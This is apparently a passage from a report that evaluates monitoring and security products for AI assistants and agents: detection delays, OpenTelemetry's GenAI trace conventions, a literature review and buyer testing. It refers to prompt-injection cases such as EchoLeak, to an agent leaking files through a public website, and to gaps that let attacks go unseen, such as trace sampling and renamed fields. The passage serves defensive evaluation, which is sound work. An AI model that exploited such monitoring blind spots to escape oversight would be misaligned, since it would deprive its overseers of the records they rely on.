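The delay is short for one request but adds up for an agent. If the product takes 100 milliseconds to check each tool result, an agent that reads 50 of them one after another waits five seconds in total. Most users would probably accept that for a task that takes several minutes.

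CrowdStrike also counts more than 200 prompt injection techniques, up from over 180 in December 2025. The count measures how finely CrowdStrike classifies attacks, not how many it detects. A detector could recognise a typical example of every technique and still miss most attacks that use new wording.

The white paper's evidence of a growing threat has similar gaps. On the machines CrowdStrike monitors, its analysts found 2.5 times as many leads (signs worth investigating) from agents as from people. The paper doesn't include how much work the agents did or how many leads turned out to be attacks. If agents performed ten times as many actions as people, an agent's action would have been a quarter as likely as a person's to produce a lead.

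### OpenTelemetry and the prompts it leaves out by default

A company that uses several of these products needs them to read the same records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details of a model call, so a company can change its monitoring tool without rewriting its applications.

Each call produces a span, the record of one step in a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sorts the fields in a span by how strongly the project recommends them. The table shows the main fields and applies them to the first model call in the contract example.

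| Level | Main fields | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider | A chat request and the provider's name |
| Required under certain conditions | Model requested, conversation identifier, error type | The model's name and the employee's conversation |
| Recommended | Token counts, model that answered, reason the answer ended | The lengths of the input and the reply |
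| Opt-in | Messages to the model, its replies, system instructions, tool definitions | The hidden passage and the request for another search |

Software that follows the conventions therefore doesn't record prompts and answers unless someone switches this on. OpenTelemetry warns that this text is likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. The default is reasonable for privacy, but it omits the text an investigator would need in a case like EchoLeak. The default fields are more useful against stolen API keys, because they include the model and the token counts.

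With text recording switched on, the conventions label each message by its role, such as user or tool, so an investigator could tell that the contract's text came from a tool. But the fields for a model call don't show that the document came from an outside supplier, or identify the employee. The deployer has to add both details itself, and without the document's origin it can't write a rule about outside documents.

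Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A company that keeps a random 10% of traces has a 90% chance of losing the trace of a single attack. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a call, including the operation, provider and model, so that a tool can decide whether to keep the call's record. A company could use these fields to keep every call to a particular model, but it couldn't use them to pick out a call in which the assistant later emails a stranger, because the tool decides before the email is sent. Some tools wait until the trace is complete before they decide, which takes more memory.

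The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry marks them as in development, along with those in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Greptime (2026), a company that sells a database for telemetry, lists changes in each of five recent versions, including new fields for tool calls in version 1.38, conventions for MCP in 1.39 and a span for document searches in 1.40.

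Changes like these can disable a detector without causing an error. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". Suppose a company has 12 applications and a rule that adds up each provider's tokens using the old name. If five applications switch to the new name, the rule will count only the other seven, and a thief could use a key from one of the five without being noticed. OpenTelemetry recommends that existing software keep using the old version of the conventions by default, which avoids sudden changes but allows both names to be in use at once. The core fields have changed little since version 1.37, so a company can reasonably start using them now.

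OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, on 21 August, the conventions were still in development and the new repository had no official release. In May, Greptime had found no public timetable for a stable version.

Some popular software uses different field names. Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications stores prompts under its own names, according to a user's post on the company's forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, so tracing tools such as Phoenix need an adapter to extract them. A security team that searched only the standard field would find no prompts from these applications and might conclude that there were none.

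### What a review of 94 sources found

Naveed and colleagues' review lists 60 tools, of which 24 are subscription services, 22 are open source and four come from cloud providers. The other ten are in-house systems and research prototypes, which most companies can't simply buy.

None of the 94 sources covers all five layers of a deployed system. Among the tools, five subscription services have the broadest coverage: Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic and Superwise. Each covers four layers, so their customers need something else for the fifth. A tool may count as covering a layer without being able to detect attacks there. For example, a tool that measures how long an agent's tool calls take would count as covering the agent layer.

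The table breaks down the evidence from the 78 sources that present an approach or tool. The gray literature (publications outside journals and conferences) is mostly tool websites and preprints.

| Evidence | Journals and conferences | Gray literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

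Product websites therefore offer few test results and often give usage figures instead. Coralogix, for example, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. Such figures suggest that the software can handle heavy traffic, but they don't measure how many problems it detects. A tool without a published evaluation may still work well.

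Naveed and colleagues' review sorts what tools monitor into 15 properties, such as data quality, fairness and operational performance. Attacks have no separate category and fall under "safety", which also covers harmful content and policy breaches. The review places safety only in the layer where the model produces its output. Stolen computing power would presumably count as an operational performance problem, and poisoned data as a data quality problem.

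This classification makes it impossible to count how many of the 60 tools detect attacks, because a tool that blocks insults and one that blocks prompt injection could both count as monitoring safety. The search terms also favoured engineering tools. They included "monitoring", "observability" and "drift detection", but not "security" or "attack", so the search may have missed security products described in other terms.

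The review does show where help is scarce after an alert. Naveed and colleagues counted how many sources report each of 19 difficulties and how many address it. Thirty-one sources report the most common difficulty, finding the part of the system that caused a problem, but only a few address it. Thirty report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and ten address these. By contrast, 30 sources try to make a tool's results easier to understand or act on, although only eight report this as a difficulty.

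A source was counted if it addressed even one aspect of a difficulty, so these counts measure how much attention each difficulty gets. They fit the accounts of practitioners who traced faults by hand, and investigating an attack takes the same work. If an assistant sends a stolen document, most tools leave the analyst to find out whether the instruction came from the user, an email or a saved memory.

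### Testing a product before buying it

Independent tests would help buyers most with filters and AIDR, whose value depends on their error rates. Liu's comparison, described earlier, covered only classifiers that anyone can download. A commercial service may use a newer model or add other checks, so the results don't directly apply to it.

Contracts can also discourage testing. Naveed and colleagues excluded gray literature whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors without permission. Buyers should therefore check whether a contract lets them test the product and publish the results.

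A buyer can run its own small test by planting attacks in copies of its documents. If it plants 100 varied attacks and the product catches 99, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 94.6% to 99.97%, assuming the attacks are independent and typical of those the buyer faces. That result would be consistent with CrowdStrike's 99%, but also with a product that misses one attack in 20.

The false-positive rate needs a much larger test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the buyer would need about 30,000 harmless requests without one false alarm, because

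0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A company with a busy assistant could replay that many past requests in a few days. It would have to be sure that none was an attack, and it might be sending employees' private text to a vendor it hadn't yet chosen.

### New tools or existing ones

CrowdStrike argues in a white paper that AI needs a new class of security product, as personal computers and cloud services did. It says existing posture management tools can't observe an agent while it works, filters can't follow its actions across devices and clouds, and tools that look for leaked data can't tell that someone has hijacked the agent. A company that buys these products separately may receive a weak signal from each and never connect them.

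The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this argument, because the company didn't connect the signals from its tools in time. However, it already had a SIEM, the central log store that security teams use to connect such signals, and staff could overlook a new product's alerts in the same way.

Other evidence supports the use of existing tools. IBM's study and MITRE's catalogue suggest that many attacks on AI systems rely on ordinary weaknesses and methods. The Ray miners, the LiteLLM malware and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face all left signs in process lists, network connections or cloud logs. A security team could have looked for those signs without reading any prompts.

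CrowdStrike's own statements also support this side. At Guardian's launch, its chief executive, George Kurtz, said, "AI hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed." CrowdStrike also says in the white paper that its existing sensor already recorded the relevant behaviour of programs when agents became a security problem. If so, CrowdStrike has added a useful new source of context to an existing tool, not created a new class of security.

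Older tools could also have prevented the problem in one of the white paper's examples. An agent had to share internal files with colleagues and exposed the files by using a public file-sharing website. Nobody had attacked the agent. A rule that blocks such websites could have prevented this, as could software that checks outgoing files. A record of the prompt would mainly help to explain afterwards why the agent chose that website.

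The paper also presents GTG-1002's campaign as an attack on a model provider, although the group targeted companies and government agencies. An AIDR product at one of those targets would not have recorded the group's prompts, so ordinary logs were the better place to look for signs of the attack.

EchoLeak is the strongest case for keeping records that older tools don't, because the attack would have looked routine in the customer's network logs. A tool that reads the text the model receives, or traces its source, could detect such an attack. But Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, so the customer could have used such a tool only if Microsoft had granted access.

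What a company should buy first depends on how it uses AI. A company that trains models on its own servers can get a lot of protection by extending its existing monitoring to those machines. A company whose developers let agents run commands on their laptops has more reason to buy a product that links prompts to the agents' actions. If staff use only an assistant hosted by a provider, a sensor on their laptops will record little of what the assistant does, so the provider's audit logs matter more.

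Cost can also influence the choice. CrowdStrike warns that agents produce far more telemetry than people or ordinary applications, and that sending it to another company's SIEM can become expensive. CrowdStrike stores Guardian's data in its own SIEM without a separate charge based on volume. This may save customers money, but it gives them a reason to keep their evidence with one vendor and makes it harder to leave.

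### The eight needs and the five product types

The table rates each product type against the eight needs drawn from practitioners' requests and the cases. The ratings are judgements based on published descriptions and the tests discussed above, and an individual product may do better or worse than its type. "Met" would mean that one product of that type was enough to cover the need. No type reaches that standard for any need, partly because several needs involve other companies or decisions that only managers can make.

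| Need | Model-quality monitors | Tracing tools | Posture management | Filters | AIDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Linked records of each request | Partly met: can match a prediction to its outcome | Partly met: link model and tool calls, but not every layer | Unmet: lists systems and settings, not requests | Unmet: check text without linking it to other layers | Partly met: links prompts to actions for supported agents |
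| 2. Current list of AI in use | Unmet: cover only models that a team has connected | Unmet: cover only applications that a team has connected | Partly met: may miss personal accounts and plug-ins | Unmet: receive only traffic that someone routes through them | Partly met: may miss unmanaged devices |
| 3. Independent tests against attacks | Unmet: SageMaker's published tests didn't simulate an attacker | Unmet: tool websites mostly give usage figures, not error rates | Unmet: checks settings, so it has no recall for live attacks | Partly met: Liu tested free classifiers, not full commercial services | Unmet: CrowdStrike's 99% comes from its own test |
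| 4. Few alerts, with context | Unmet: an alert names a changed feature, not who sent the data | Partly met: give detailed context, but someone has to find the right trace | Unmet: reports unsafe settings, not attacks in progress | Partly met: identify the suspicious text, but give little history | Partly met: adds device and user context, but CrowdStrike gives no false-positive rate |
| 5. Easy set-up for small teams | Partly met: can propose limits, which still need adjusting | Partly met: easy to connect, but teams must write attack rules | Partly met: can scan automatically, but someone must judge the results | Partly met: work ready-made, but need a suitable threshold | Partly met: CrowdStrike offers expert monitoring as a separate service |
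| 6. An owner and a plan for each alert | Unmet: can notify an engineer but can't give that person authority | Unmet: leave the response to the team | Unmet: can't decide who may stop a system | Partly met: can block text, but don't plan for attacks they miss | Partly met: can contain an attack, but the customer must set the rules |
| 7. Shared evidence during an attack | Unmet: keep data in the deployer's own account | Partly met: common field names help, but don't settle who shares what | Unmet: holds no record of the attack itself | Unmet: a blocked prompt doesn't by itself warn other victims | Partly met: CrowdStrike passes new techniques to its own customers |
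| 8. Long-lasting logs that protect private text | Partly met: customers can store inputs, but must protect them | Partly met: can store full text, but customers must set limits | Unmet: doesn't keep the text of requests | Partly met: can remove private data, but aren't a long-term log store | Partly met: can disguise private data, but CrowdStrike's launch post gives no storage period |
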